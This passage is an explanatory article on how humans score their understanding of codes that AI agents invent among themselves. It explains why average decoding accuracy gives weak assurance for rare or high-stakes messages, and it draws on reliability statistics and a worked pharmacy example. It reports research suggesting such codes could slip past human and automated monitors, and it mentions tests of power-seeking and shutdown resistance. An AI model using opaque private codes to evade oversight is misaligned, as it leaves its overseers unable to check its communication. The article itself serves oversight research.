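# Average intelligibility scores and assurance-grade understanding in the human oversight of AI agents' messages

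## How people score the readability of codes that AI agents invent

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. When several agents must cooperate and can send each other signals, they often develop a code that no person designed, a process researchers call emergent communication. The symbols in such an invented protocol have no human dictionary, and their meanings depend only on how one agent sends them and how another reacts.

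Linguists and machine-learning researchers study the codes that AI agents invent as small laboratory models of how a language arises. People who supervise agents want to know what the agents are passing to one another, so they need a decoder, which is a dictionary, model or procedure that turns a message into something a person can read. Researchers usually score a decoder by its average performance on typical messages. A high average may not justify trusting the decoder's reading of an unusual or dangerous message, which is often the kind a supervisor most needs to get right.

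Agents that already write fluent English also invent protocols. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) paired agents built on large language models and gave them an imaginary alien patient to treat. One agent could observe the patient and the other held the treatment manual. Every character they exchanged used up time, and they got no reward for secrecy. When limited to 150 characters a round and allowed to agree on conventions between rounds, pairs built on the strongest models drifted from English to strings such as "@L12gA", an instruction to play a gentle tone at all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left.

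### The referential game

Most research on invented protocols uses some form of the referential game, which descends from the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, played it with two neural networks, a sender and a receiver. One round goes like this:

1. The software draws two photographs at random and marks one as the target.
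2. The sender gets both photographs and the mark.
3. The sender picks one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, none of which means anything at the start.
4. The receiver gets the symbol and the two photographs, in random order and without the mark, and points to one of them.
5. If the receiver has pointed to the target, both agents earn 1. Otherwise both earn 0.

Training repeats this game tens of thousands of times and makes the choices that led to a reward more likely. Suppose the sender happens to emit symbol 7 for a dog and the receiver happens to point to the dog. Both earn a reward, and both become slightly more likely to do the same again. After enough rounds, symbol 7 has a use that nobody assigned to it.

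In the best configurations, the receiver found the target every time. To see whether the symbols had meanings a person would recognise, Lazaridou and her co-authors grouped the objects by the symbol the sender used most often for each, then compared the groups with 20 everyday categories such as mammal and weapon. The best match scored 46% out of a possible 100%, which was 27 points above chance. One sender design used only two symbols and still won 99% of its rounds.

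So success at the game measures how well the agents understand each other, not how well a person could understand them. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, re-examined the same games and found that the two agents' internal representations of the pictures matched each other almost perfectly but did not capture the conceptual properties of the objects in them. More recently, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, trained agents that picked the right photograph about 95% of the time, but the agents' messages bore almost no systematic relation to the photographs' labelled attributes.

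### From message to gloss to score

*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) used a larger version of the game. The sender might see a giraffe and send six symbols from a vocabulary of 64. The receiver then had to find that picture among ten. The nine distractors could be unrelated (a fire hydrant), related (a cow) or more giraffes. The researchers trained a translation program, the decoder, on the recorded messages and a separate collection of English picture captions, with no message paired with its English equivalent. The decoder then produced an English sentence for each message. Such a human-readable reading of a message is called a gloss.

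The simplest way to score glosses is decoding accuracy. Take n test messages, and for each one record c = 1 if the gloss is correct and c = 0 if it is wrong. Then

decoding accuracy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

Every message counts equally in this sum. The hard part is choosing who or what judges whether a gloss is correct. Levy and her co-authors had no true translations to check against, so they compared each gloss with five captions that people had written for the target picture and kept the best match. Their scores, such as BLEU (a measure of shared word sequences), allow partial credit, but they too are averages over a test set.

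One weakness of that yardstick is that a caption describes the picture, while the message may encode something else. The same researchers suspect that, when all ten candidates show giraffes, the agents rely on things like camera angle, background and object size. A gloss that reads "a giraffe standing in a field" could then score well without matching what the message does in the game. Interpretability researchers would call such a gloss plausible (convincing to a reader) but not faithful (true of the system). In one published example, the gloss ended with a mouse that was not in the picture.

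Another method is to give the message or its gloss to a listener and test whether the listener can do the receiver's job. The listener can be a person or a model listener, a program that stands in for a human reader. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to pick a flag from ten candidates based on a description by GPT-4o, a model that handles both images and text. People were right 85% of the time with plain English descriptions of up to five words, and 43% of the time with one word from an invented code and no dictionary. Some of that drop surely comes from having one word instead of up to five. A second copy of GPT-4o, also without the dictionary, scored 71% on the invented words, so using it as the model listener would have badly overestimated how readable the code was to people.

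Even a receiver's success at its task can be a misleading sign that it has understood a message. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) illustrates this with a thought experiment. One language has a name for each of three shapes, while another has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the size of the shape. If all that counts is pulling the right lever, the best translation of "hexagon" is "few", even though it gives the listener a false belief about the shape.

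They therefore defined a good translation as one that gives the listener the same belief. Write β(z, x) for the listener's probabilities about what the speaker has observed, given message z and the listener's own observation x. The quality of z′ as a translation of z is

q(z, z′) = E[ D( β(z, X) ‖ β(z′, X) ) ]

where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when the two beliefs agree and grows as they diverge. The E is an average over the situations in which speakers would use the two messages. A situation that almost never arises therefore adds little to q unless the beliefs diverge enormously there. This is a more careful criterion than counting correct glosses, and it is still a mean.

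Some scores need no decoder. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how surprising a message is to a language model trained on English. Perplexity shows how far a code has moved from English, but that distance is only loosely related to how hard the code is to learn. When the researchers swapped a new agent into an established pair, the code's resemblance to English did not determine how well the new agent learned it.

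### What a mean score is good for

Average scores are useful for comparing protocols, decoders or training methods. If the test set and the judge stay fixed, a difference between two means is evidence that one option gives more readable messages than the other, and a large difference can be detected with little data. Carmeli and colleagues averaged 300 rounds for each figure in their main experiments, which keeps the standard error below three percentage points.

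Researchers use these scores to compare codes and the conditions that produce them. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) compares two protocols by training a classifier to recover an agent's situation from its symbols. The classifier was right 58% of the time on the invented protocol and 100% on a hand-designed one, where guessing would give 25%. Levy and colleagues ranked four kinds of game by how well the resulting codes translated. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) compares training methods by having people play the listener. Models trained on success alone became more accurate, but their messages were much longer and they did not improve over the course of a game. Models also penalized for length became both briefer and more accurate as the game went on.

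These rankings hold for the particular codes that the researchers tested. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) reports training the same system 25 times from different random starting points, then pairing senders and receivers from different runs, for 600 pairings in all. Each sender communicated very well with its own receiver, but receivers from other runs could not read its messages, and no relabelling of the symbols came close to closing the gap. A decoder's score on one protocol is therefore weak evidence of how well it would read the protocol that emerges after retraining. Levy and colleagues found that translation quality on the same test pictures was uncorrelated across runs of the same game, so two decoders can have nearly the same mean score and fail on different messages.

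### What an overseer needs

In an invented example, a hospital pharmacy uses a group of robots to carry medicines to the wards. The robots trained together and developed their own protocol for sharing lifts, corridors and storage drawers. A decoder translates each message into English on a supervisor's screen, and it correctly translates 98% of a test set of 10,000 messages. Most messages are routine ("lift 2 free", "ward 6 delivered"), but about 1 in 1,000 reports a hazard, such as a leaking container or a refrigerated drug that has become too warm.

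The pharmacy needs little more than the 98% average to choose between this decoder and a rival that scores 91%. The supervisor, however, has to read one particular message correctly, and soon enough to stop a robot. The average is a poor guide to that reading if accuracy differs by kind of message, and it can differ widely. *What Does a Meow Mean?* (2026) tested how people interpret a cat-like companion robot whose designers chose its signals with human readers in mind. Removing the robot's display cut accuracy by 25% for signals that initiated an exchange and by 1% for signals that responded to one.

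Averaging can also erase a pattern completely. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), written with human monitoring and fault detection in mind, describes a game in which the payoffs change at random every round. One agent always announces its next move truthfully, and the other always uses that announcement to choose its best reply. A common metric pools the messages and replies over all rounds and ignores the payoffs, so its expected value is zero, as if the second agent paid no attention to the messages. The researchers also trained agents with the opposite defect, whose messages carried information about the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent. A supervisor who understood such a message perfectly would still be wrong to expect the receiving agent to act on it.

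Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could analyse their agents' codes, and new agents could learn many of them, but under generous conditions. Both the researchers and the new agents saw the patient's state alongside the messages. The new agents also had unlimited time to think, and their partners answered when asked what a symbol meant. A real monitor has limited attention, often cannot see what the agents see, and may get no answers. The researchers therefore argue that the codes could defeat human and automated monitors in practice. This argument is reasonable, but they did not test it on people.

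### Rare, off-distribution and high-stakes messages

A message can be hard to vouch for on three separate grounds, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others. People often call all the messages that an average might miss "edge cases", which hides these differences.

A rare message is of a kind that seldom occurs in normal use but can occur in the test distribution, such as the pharmacy's hazard reports. The only problem is too few samples, so the remedy is to collect more of that kind, from longer logs or from hazards that the staff stage on purpose. The number needed can be calculated, and it is larger than most people expect. Some research discards rare messages instead. Before looking for rules in one of their datasets, Vanderplaetse and colleagues dropped as an outlier any message that made up less than 15% of what a sender produced for a given combination of shapes. This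 is sensible for finding the main rules of a code, but the resulting rules don't cover unusual messages.

How much people learn from watching a code in use also depends on how the code is built. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues distinguish messages that break down into reusable parts, such as "12s" for 12 seconds, from atomic ones such as "P4", whose meaning can't be worked out from other messages. Newcomers who had watched more rounds asked fewer questions about messages with reusable parts, but extra history made no measurable difference for atomic codes. If robots report a leak with an atomic code, seeing more of their messages about lifts will not help anyone decode it.

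An off-distribution message comes from a situation that the test distribution does not contain. Suppose the pharmacy gathered its 10,000 messages over ordinary weeks, and then a fire alarm shuts the lifts with half the robots between floors. Even a million more messages from ordinary weeks would not show whether people can understand what the robots send during the alarm. Assurance has to come from situations that testers build deliberately, from some understanding of how the protocol produces its messages, or from a rule that the robots stop when conditions are unfamiliar. Staged hazards may only partly stand in for real ones, since a robot may send a different message for a puddle of coloured water than for a real leak.

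Published test sets do little to test codes on unfamiliar material. In the four games of Levy and colleagues, only 1% to 7% of test messages had not appeared in training. Carmeli and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics may not capture how a code generalises to images outside the distribution they used.

A high-stakes message is one whose misreading would cause serious harm, however common it is. The robots might announce many times an hour which patient's medicine is in which drawer. Such messages are neither rare nor unfamiliar, and the test set would be full of them. What goes wrong is the scoring, since decoding accuracy charges the same for confusing two patients as for confusing two lifts. The referential game has the same feature built into its payoff, where every wrong answer earns 0. The natural repair is to attach a weight w to each message according to the harm that its misreading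 would do:

harm-weighted error = [ w₁(1 − c₁) + w₂(1 − c₂) + … + wₙ(1 − cₙ) ] / n

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary error rate. Decoding a hazard as "lift 2 free" is worse than decoding a free lift as a hazard, so in practice the weight should depend on the wrong gloss as well as the true meaning. These weights can't be derived from test messages, however many there are, so someone who knows the hospital has to choose them and defend the choice.

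A message that belongs to all three groups, such as a report of a leaking chemotherapy drug during the fire, needs all three kinds of evidence.

Engineers gather this sort of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the pharmacy, the central claim might be that the supervisor will read hazard reports correctly and in time to stop a robot. The evidence could include mathematical bounds on error rates, experiments that decode invented codes, tests that alter a message or search for the worst case, programs that translate a model's internal numbers into English, studies of human readers, and records of what working agents have sent. Understanding is assurance-grade when the evidence is strong enough to support the claim and the people making it declare its limits and error rate.

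## What a mean accuracy can and cannot guarantee

A mean can carry a mathematical guarantee. Andreas and colleagues proved one for q, which measures how much, on average, the beliefs produced by a message diverge from those produced by its translation. The guarantee covers the average result of many exchanges, so it gives a supervisor almost no protection in any one rare exchange.

### From matching beliefs to matching rewards

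The theorem compares two pairs of players. In one pair, the speaker and the listener share a language. In the other, the same speaker's messages reach the listener through a translator. The listener takes one action, and both players earn a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on what each of them observed and on the action. Each listener is rational, meaning that they choose the action with the highest expected reward given their beliefs. If q is at most D for the translations in use, then

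mean reward with the translator ≥ mean reward with a shared language − √(2D)

The proof takes four steps:

1. Write δ for the total variation distance between the two beliefs, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality makes the divergence at least 2δ² in every situation, so the average of δ² is at most D/2.
2. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares (Jensen's inequality), so the average of δ is at most √(D/2).
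3. For any fixed action, two beliefs at distance δ give expected rewards that differ by at most δ. Moving from the original belief to the translated one therefore lowers the expected reward of the best action by at most δ. The listener with the translator picks an action that looks at least as good. Moving back to the original belief costs at most another δ, so in each situation the translator costs the players at most 2δ.
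4. The average of 2δ over all situations is at most 2√(D/2), which equals √(2D).

The printed proof has one gap. It averages the divergence over situations in which speakers would use both the message and its translation, but averages the reward over situations at their ordinary frequency. The bound requires the two sets of weights to agree. Andreas and colleagues also call the games in the theorem idealised and offer the result as intuition, and their experiments use games that don't meet its conditions.

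Suppose that the pharmacy's robots report a leak in one situation that has probability 0.001. The gloss diverges from the message there by 5 nats (the unit of divergence under natural logarithms) and matches perfectly everywhere else. Then D = 0.001 × 5 = 0.005, and √(2 × 0.005) = 0.1, so the theorem guarantees that translation lowers mean reward by at most 0.1. The actual loss is at most 0.001, because the reward can only fall in that one situation. But if the original message leaves no doubt about the leak, a divergence of 5 nats means that a supervisor who relies on the gloss gives the leak a probability of e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. The theorem's guarantee therefore holds even though the supervisor misreads the message about the leak.

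The same steps can bound the loss in a single situation. If the situation has probability π, its divergence can be as large as D/π, so the loss there is at most √(2D/π). With π = 0.001 and D = 0.005, the bound is about 3.2, which is uninformative because the reward can't fall by more than 1. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 on leak reports, the translator would need D = 0.000005, a thousandth of the 0.005 that guarantees the same limit on the average loss.

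Minimising q works well for rare messages in one respect. Andreas and colleagues show that it finds the phrase closest in meaning, however rarely people use it, whereas a conventional translation system picks the phrase people most often use in similar situations. If a gloss gives zero probability to what the message reports, the divergence is infinite, and so is q. But the researchers can't compute the full sum in practice, so they estimate it from randomly drawn situations. A thousand draws have a 37% chance of missing a situation with probability 0.001, and a missed situation adds nothing to the estimate. The decoder's vocabulary may also lack rare words. In one of their games, it included only words that appeared at least five times in the human data.

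### Counting hazard messages

A decoder with 98% accuracy misreads 200 of the pharmacy's 10,000 test messages. About 10 of the 10,000 are hazard reports, and all 10 could be among the 200 it misreads. A decoder that misread every hazard report and nothing else would score 99.9%.

Suppose that the staff check the hazard reports separately and find all 10 correct. A decoder that misreads a share e of hazard reports still reads n of them correctly in a row with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that n correct readings leave open at the usual 95% confidence:

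e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 10 the limit is about 26%. A decoder that misreads a quarter of all hazard reports would pass this check about one time in 18.

| Hazard error rate to rule out | Correct hazard readings needed, with no errors | Messages to collect at random | Time, at 10,000 messages in four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 26% | 10 | 10,000 | 4 weeks |
| above 1% | 299 | 299,000 | 2.3 years |
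| above 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,995,000 | 23 years |

A single misreading raises these counts. With one error in the sample, the staff need 473 hazard reports instead of 299 to support the 1% limit. The 0.1% target is not excessive, because the robots send about 130 hazard reports a year at this rate of traffic. An error rate of 1% would mean more than one misread hazard every year, and 0.1% would mean about one every eight years.

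In the classical sense, 95% confidence means that a system worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). This describes the test procedure, not the probability that this particular decoder is good enough.

The staff could skip the separate count of hazard errors only if the mean accuracy were nearly perfect. If hazard reports are 0.1% of messages and the overall error rate is E, the hazard error rate can be as high as E/0.001. Keeping that below 1% requires E to be below 0.001%, or 1 error in 100,000 messages. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 test messages with no errors of any kind. Counting hazard errors separately takes about as many random messages, but it allows other errors, such as confusing lift 2 with lift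 3. The decoder's actual error rate of 2% is high enough that it could be misreading every hazard report.

All these counts also assume that each reading is an independent trial. Ten hazard reports about the same dripping container are closer to one trial than to ten. Salako and Zhao model this dependence with two parameters, the error rate x and the probability λ that an error is immediately followed by another. If the trials are independent, λ equals x. If λ is 1, either every reading is an error or none is, so a thousand correct readings provide exactly as much evidence as one.

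Their formula shows how much the evidence weakens when errors cluster. Suppose a decoder misreads 1% of hazard reports. If its errors are independent, it has a 5% chance of reading 299 reports without a mistake. If each error has a 90% chance of being followed immediately by another, and the overall error rate is still 1%, that chance rises to 73%, and the staff need nearly 3,000 correct readings in a row for the same confidence. Salako and Zhao applied the model to a nuclear plant's protection system and concluded that assuming independence can make reliability assessments extremely optimistic. Misreadings of an invented code are likely to cluster, because a decoder that has learned the wrong meaning for a symbol will get it wrong every time.

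Staging hazards would cut the number of messages needed from 3 million to 3,000, and spreading the staged hazards over many drugs, wards and robots would reduce the clustering. It would still be uncertain how well staged leaks represent real ones.

### When the mix of messages changes

Engineers who test safety-critical software call the mix of inputs it meets in real use its operational profile. Test cases must come up with the same probability in testing as in operation, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains. When the two differ, there is a simple bound on the damage. Let m stand for a message together with the situation in which a robot sends it. Write T(m) for its frequency in testing, U(m) for its frequency in use, and e(m) for the chance that the decoder misreads it. Then

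error in use = Σ U(m) e(m) = Σ T(m) × [U(m)/T(m)] × e(m) ≤ B × error in testing

where B is the largest value of U(m)/T(m), known as the density ratio. If no message becomes more than three times as common as it was in the test set, the error rate can at most triple.

In a heatwave, warm refrigerators might push hazard reports from 1 message in 1,000 to 1 in 20. B is then 50, and the bound on the 98% decoder's error rate is 50 × 2% = 100%, which is useless. Staff who know that only the share of hazard reports has changed can calculate a tighter bound. In the worst case, the decoder misreads every hazard report, which contributes 5 percentage points, and errors on routine messages contribute about 1.8, for a total of 6.8%. The hazard-only calculation above is the extreme case, where every message is a hazard report and B is 1,000.

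The bound breaks down completely where T(m) is zero, as in the fire alarm, because the density ratio is then infinite. The most anyone can prove is

error in use ≤ B × error in testing + share of messages from untested situations

where B now covers only the situations that testing reached. While the alarm lasts, the last term could be 100%.

m includes the situation because a familiar string can mean something different in a new situation. A robot in a fire might send the string that normally means "lift 2 free" to report that lift 2 is empty and stuck between floors. A monitor that looked only for unfamiliar strings would not flag this message, even though nobody has tested that string in that situation.

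Someone also has to know U(m) beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observed that a program's reliability is always relative to its environment; the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others. They knew of no way to use test results from one environment to predict reliability in another, because nobody could measure how much stress an environment puts on software. The density ratio would measure this if the pharmacy knew how often each kind of message will occur next summer.

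Testers can also oversample the inputs most likely to cause failure and then weight the results back to normal frequencies. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes this method, called importance sampling, as one of the usual ways to estimate rare risks. The pharmacy could test 3,000 hazard reports and 3,000 routine messages, then give the hazard reports their true weight of 0.001 in the overall error rate. This works only for situations that someone has thought to include.

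### Bounding the worst percentile

A bound on a high percentile addresses the weakness of the mean more directly. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) needed such a bound for circuits, which are small sets of a neural network's components that researchers believe carry out a particular task. They scored each input by the divergence between the circuit's output and the full network's. Researchers had mostly judged circuits by the average of such scores, but they wanted to know how badly a circuit could do on its worst inputs.

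The true 99th percentile, which they write x_p with p = 0.99, is the score that 99% of inputs stay below. Nobody can observe it, so they choose a small margin ε, draw n independent samples, sort the scores, and take the score at position (p + ε) × n, rounded up. Call that position k. The estimate is too low only if at least k of the samples fall below x_p. Each sample does so with probability p, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, the same one that counts heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The probability that the estimate is a valid upper bound is therefore

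P(estimate ≥ x_p) = F(k − 1; n, p)

where F is the chance of at most k − 1 heads in n tosses that each land heads with probability p. The result assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution of scores.

For the 99th percentile at 95% confidence, with ε = 0.005, their calculation gives n = 1,049 samples, and the tester uses the sixth-largest score as the bound. For the 99.9th percentile at 99.9% confidence, with ε = 0.0005, it gives 31,236 samples, and the tester uses the sixteenth-largest score. The margin ε keeps a single freak score from setting the bound. Without it, 299 samples would be enough for the largest score to exceed the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, the same 299 as in the count of error-free hazard messages. Using the exact formula matters in practice, because Hoeffding's inequality, a common shortcut, would require almost 14 million samples instead of 31,236.

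For the pharmacy, this method could bound a graded score for each gloss, such as its divergence from the message. But hazard reports are only 0.1% of the traffic, so all their scores could lie beyond the 99th percentile, or even the 99.9th. The percentile also doesn't limit how bad the scores beyond it can be. The method would protect the supervisor if the staff applied it to hazard reports alone, but they would again face the problem of collecting a thousand of them.

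Here too, the samples must be independent. The researchers combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 altered inputs to get a million pairs, but pairs that share an input are not independent, so they suggest counting them as only 1,000 samples. The worst scores they found were far from the average, and they expect the gap to be wider on untested data or after small shifts in distribution.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

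A count of right and wrong answers omits how close each right answer came to being wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that have not happened yet. They do so because a developer may test a model on a few hundred or a few thousand queries before the public sends it billions.

For each test query they estimate an elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that draws a refusal today may have a one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing dangerous instructions. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the top end of a distribution settles into one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel and proceed as follows:

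1. They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. They take the ten test queries with the highest scores.
3. They fit a straight line to those ten points, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. They extend the line to the point where S(ψ) = 1/n. The score at that point is the forecast for the most dangerous of n future queries.

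Extrapolating the growth in risk from the top 1% to the top 0.1% of 1,000 test queries gives a forecast for the top 0.001%, roughly the worst query in 100,000.

They tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries per substance, made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 of them, and compared each forecast with the worst of up to 90,000 held-out queries. They also tried a rival method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of the whole test set using its mean and standard deviation. Comparing the two methods therefore directly tests extrapolation from average behaviour.

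The tail method was more accurate than the bell curve, although neither was precise. Its forecasts of the worst query missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, roughly a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders for the bell curve. They came within a factor of ten 72% of the time overall, and 86% when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The tail method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, and the bell curve in 72%. The gap was much wider for forecasts of how often a seriously risky query would turn up, where the tail method was off by less than a factor of ten on average and the bell curve by a factor of thousands. The tail method also did better on multiple-choice questions that tested whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down.

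Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift. They drew their test queries and simulated public queries from the same source and changed only the number of queries. They point out that real adversaries adapt to the model and that users use it in new settings. They also warn that a line through ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test set, and that the set may be too small to reach the true tail.

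Both warnings apply to decoders. The pharmacy could use the method by running its decoder many times on each message and recording how often the gloss was wrong. A sample of 1,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no hazard report. If it contains none, the ten highest scores might belong to garbled messages about lifts, and the line would describe how lift messages go wrong. If the decoder fails on hazard reports for a different reason, such as never having learned the symbol for a leak, those failures may not fall on the same line.

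Later work has refined the method without removing this limit. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds a danger threshold τ as 1 − P(risk ≤ τ)ⁿ. If 1 query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 queries does is 63%. The researchers estimated the risk distribution from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries and used it to forecast the other 70%, so their deployment queries again resembled their test queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* instead fine-tunes a model until forecasts of its tail risk become accurate. An analogous goal for an invented protocol would be a code whose misreadings follow a regular pattern, even if they are just as frequent.

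*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where plain sampling takes too much computing. Its method splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If three successive stages each have a probability of 1 in 100, the chain has a probability of 1 in a million, and each stage is common enough to measure. According to the introduction, a change in distribution can make rare failures significantly more common, whether or not attackers cause it.

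### Where testing runs out

Engineers who certify aircraft and reactor software met these limits decades ago. Civil aviation required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation for critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini asked what a tester could conclude after running a program for t₀ hours without a failure. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the program survives a further t hours is

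R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. After a thousand hours without a failure, there is therefore an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing. In the pharmacy example, after 10 correctly read hazard reports, the chance that the decoder reads the next 10 correctly is about 50%.

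Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA using classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a program fails on each input with probability p, it fails at least once in n inputs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, they calculated that a test would have to run for over a million years before a failure was likely. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would cut this to 114 years. Even more testing would be needed in practice, since one observed failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

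Littlewood and Strigini also tried models that predict how a program's reliability improves as programmers fix its bugs. From the record of one experimental program, they calculated that finding the last bug that mattered would take about 340,000 years. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time afterwards. The problem is worse for invented protocols, because after retraining, the pharmacy's 2,995 correct readings might describe a language that the robots no longer use.

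Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which fits the pharmacy. Testing is slow because of the number of inputs a system must handle correctly during its working life, so a system that receives few inputs, each quick to test, can be tested to extreme reliability targets in a reasonable time. In their example, where each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that gets ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while one that gets a single input a month needs 16 days. Hazard reports come about once every three days. In a simulator that produced a realistic hazard every second, the robots could send 2,995 reports in 50 minutes.

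The difficulty then moves to the simulator and the judge. Looking back at their article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubts had become whether the test set-up and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether an answer is correct, can be trusted. For an invented code the oracle is the weakest part. The simulator's records show that it staged a leak, but not whether the robot's message reports the leak, the blocked corridor that resulted, or the robot's plan to go round it.

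They also pointed out that they had set no fixed limit on credible claims about software, although other writers had often cited them for limits such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Whether a claim can be supported depends on the claim itself, the confidence it needs, the system, and the money available for testing. For the pharmacy, testing 2,995 messages would be a lot of work but feasible, while testing enough to show a failure rate of one in a billion would not be feasible.

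### Prior knowledge and simpler systems

Staff who test a decoder already know how it works, how similar decoders have done, and perhaps which parts of the code it reads well, and this knowledge should count. Bayesian statistics includes it through a prior, a distribution of belief over possible error rates before testing. The danger is that the conclusion can come entirely from a convenient prior rather than from the test results.

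Conservative Bayesian inference guards against that. As Salako and Muhammad (2025) describe it in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, and the method finds the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

Suppose that the pharmacy's staff are 90% confident, before testing, that the decoder misreads at most 0.1% of hazard reports, and that they commit to nothing about the other 10%. They want to claim that it misreads at most 1%. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.1% and the other 10% just above 1%. After n correct readings, confidence in the claim is

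0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

which passes 95% at n = 83. Prior knowledge has cut the burden from 299 hazard reports to 83, and that is a real saving.

The result is also sensitive to the staff's initial confidence. If that confidence is 50%, the number rises to 326. If the staff start out 90% sure only that the error rate is within the 1% limit, their worst-case confidence stays at 90% however many messages the decoder reads correctly, because the other 10% of their belief may be in error rates just above 1%, where a long run of successes is almost as likely. Littlewood and Strigini similarly found that an observer had to be nearly convinced beforehand that a program would run for a million hours to conclude, after a thousand hours of testing, that it probably would.

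A prior confidence of 90% could come from past success, for which they offer a formula. After n successes in n earlier projects, a person with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight earlier decoders that all met the target on protocols similar to this one. For invented protocols, similarity is the most doubtful assumption, because translation quality carried over so little between training runs in the work of Levy and colleagues. Detailed knowledge of how the decoder and the robots produce and read each signal would be a better source of confidence.

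Adding a second decoder may not reduce the testing needed, because both decoders may miss the same hazards. Suppose the supervisor's screen raises an alarm if either decoder reports a hazard. Showing that a decoder misses at most 3% of hazards takes 99 correct readings. If two such decoders' misses are independent, both will miss the same hazard at most 0.09% of the time, which is within the 0.1% target. But if both learned from the same logs, in which leaks were rare, they may miss the same leaks, and the joint rate could be as high as 3%. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure on an input is evidence that the others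 will fail on it too. To measure the joint rate directly, the pharmacy still needs its 2,995 hazard reports.

Restricting the system works better. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions into separate, simple subsystems and designing the surroundings so that no single piece of software has to be extremely reliable. They mention a British guideline that never credited safety-critical nuclear software with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, so other equipment had to provide the rest of the protection. The pharmacy could stop using the invented protocol to report hazards. Leak and temperature sensors in each drawer could trip an alarm without any decoder, and the robots could report other dangers with a fixed set of twenty human-designed signals, which staff can test exhaustively on every ward.

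The decoder no longer has to meet the 0.1% limit for messages about leaks and warm refrigerators, but the staff must now show that the sensors work and that the robots use the fixed signals whenever they should. The robots would still report unlisted hazards in the invented code, and the pharmacy has no count of how often those messages are read correctly.

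## Experiments that decode invented codes

Decoding experiments have no dictionary to check against, so every one of them counts misread messages using a substitute, such as a model listener, a set of picture captions, the receiving agent or a classifier. How far an accuracy figure can be trusted depends on that substitute and on which messages are in the test set.

### The driving game

In 2017, Andreas and colleagues built a game in which two simulated cars that can't see each other must each reach a goal without colliding. At every step, each car sends the other a list of 64 numbers. The researchers also paid pairs of people to play the game using typed messages. They collected close to 400 games and more than 2,000 messages, and set aside 100 games for testing. Their decoder matched each list of numbers to the human phrase with the lowest q, meaning the phrase that would give a listener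 the most similar beliefs about the speaker's situation.

The researchers tested the translations in two ways. In the belief test, a listener reads a translated message and guesses which of two possible situations the speaker was in. In the behaviour test, a car plays the game with a partner whose messages reach it through the translator, and the researchers record how well the pair does.

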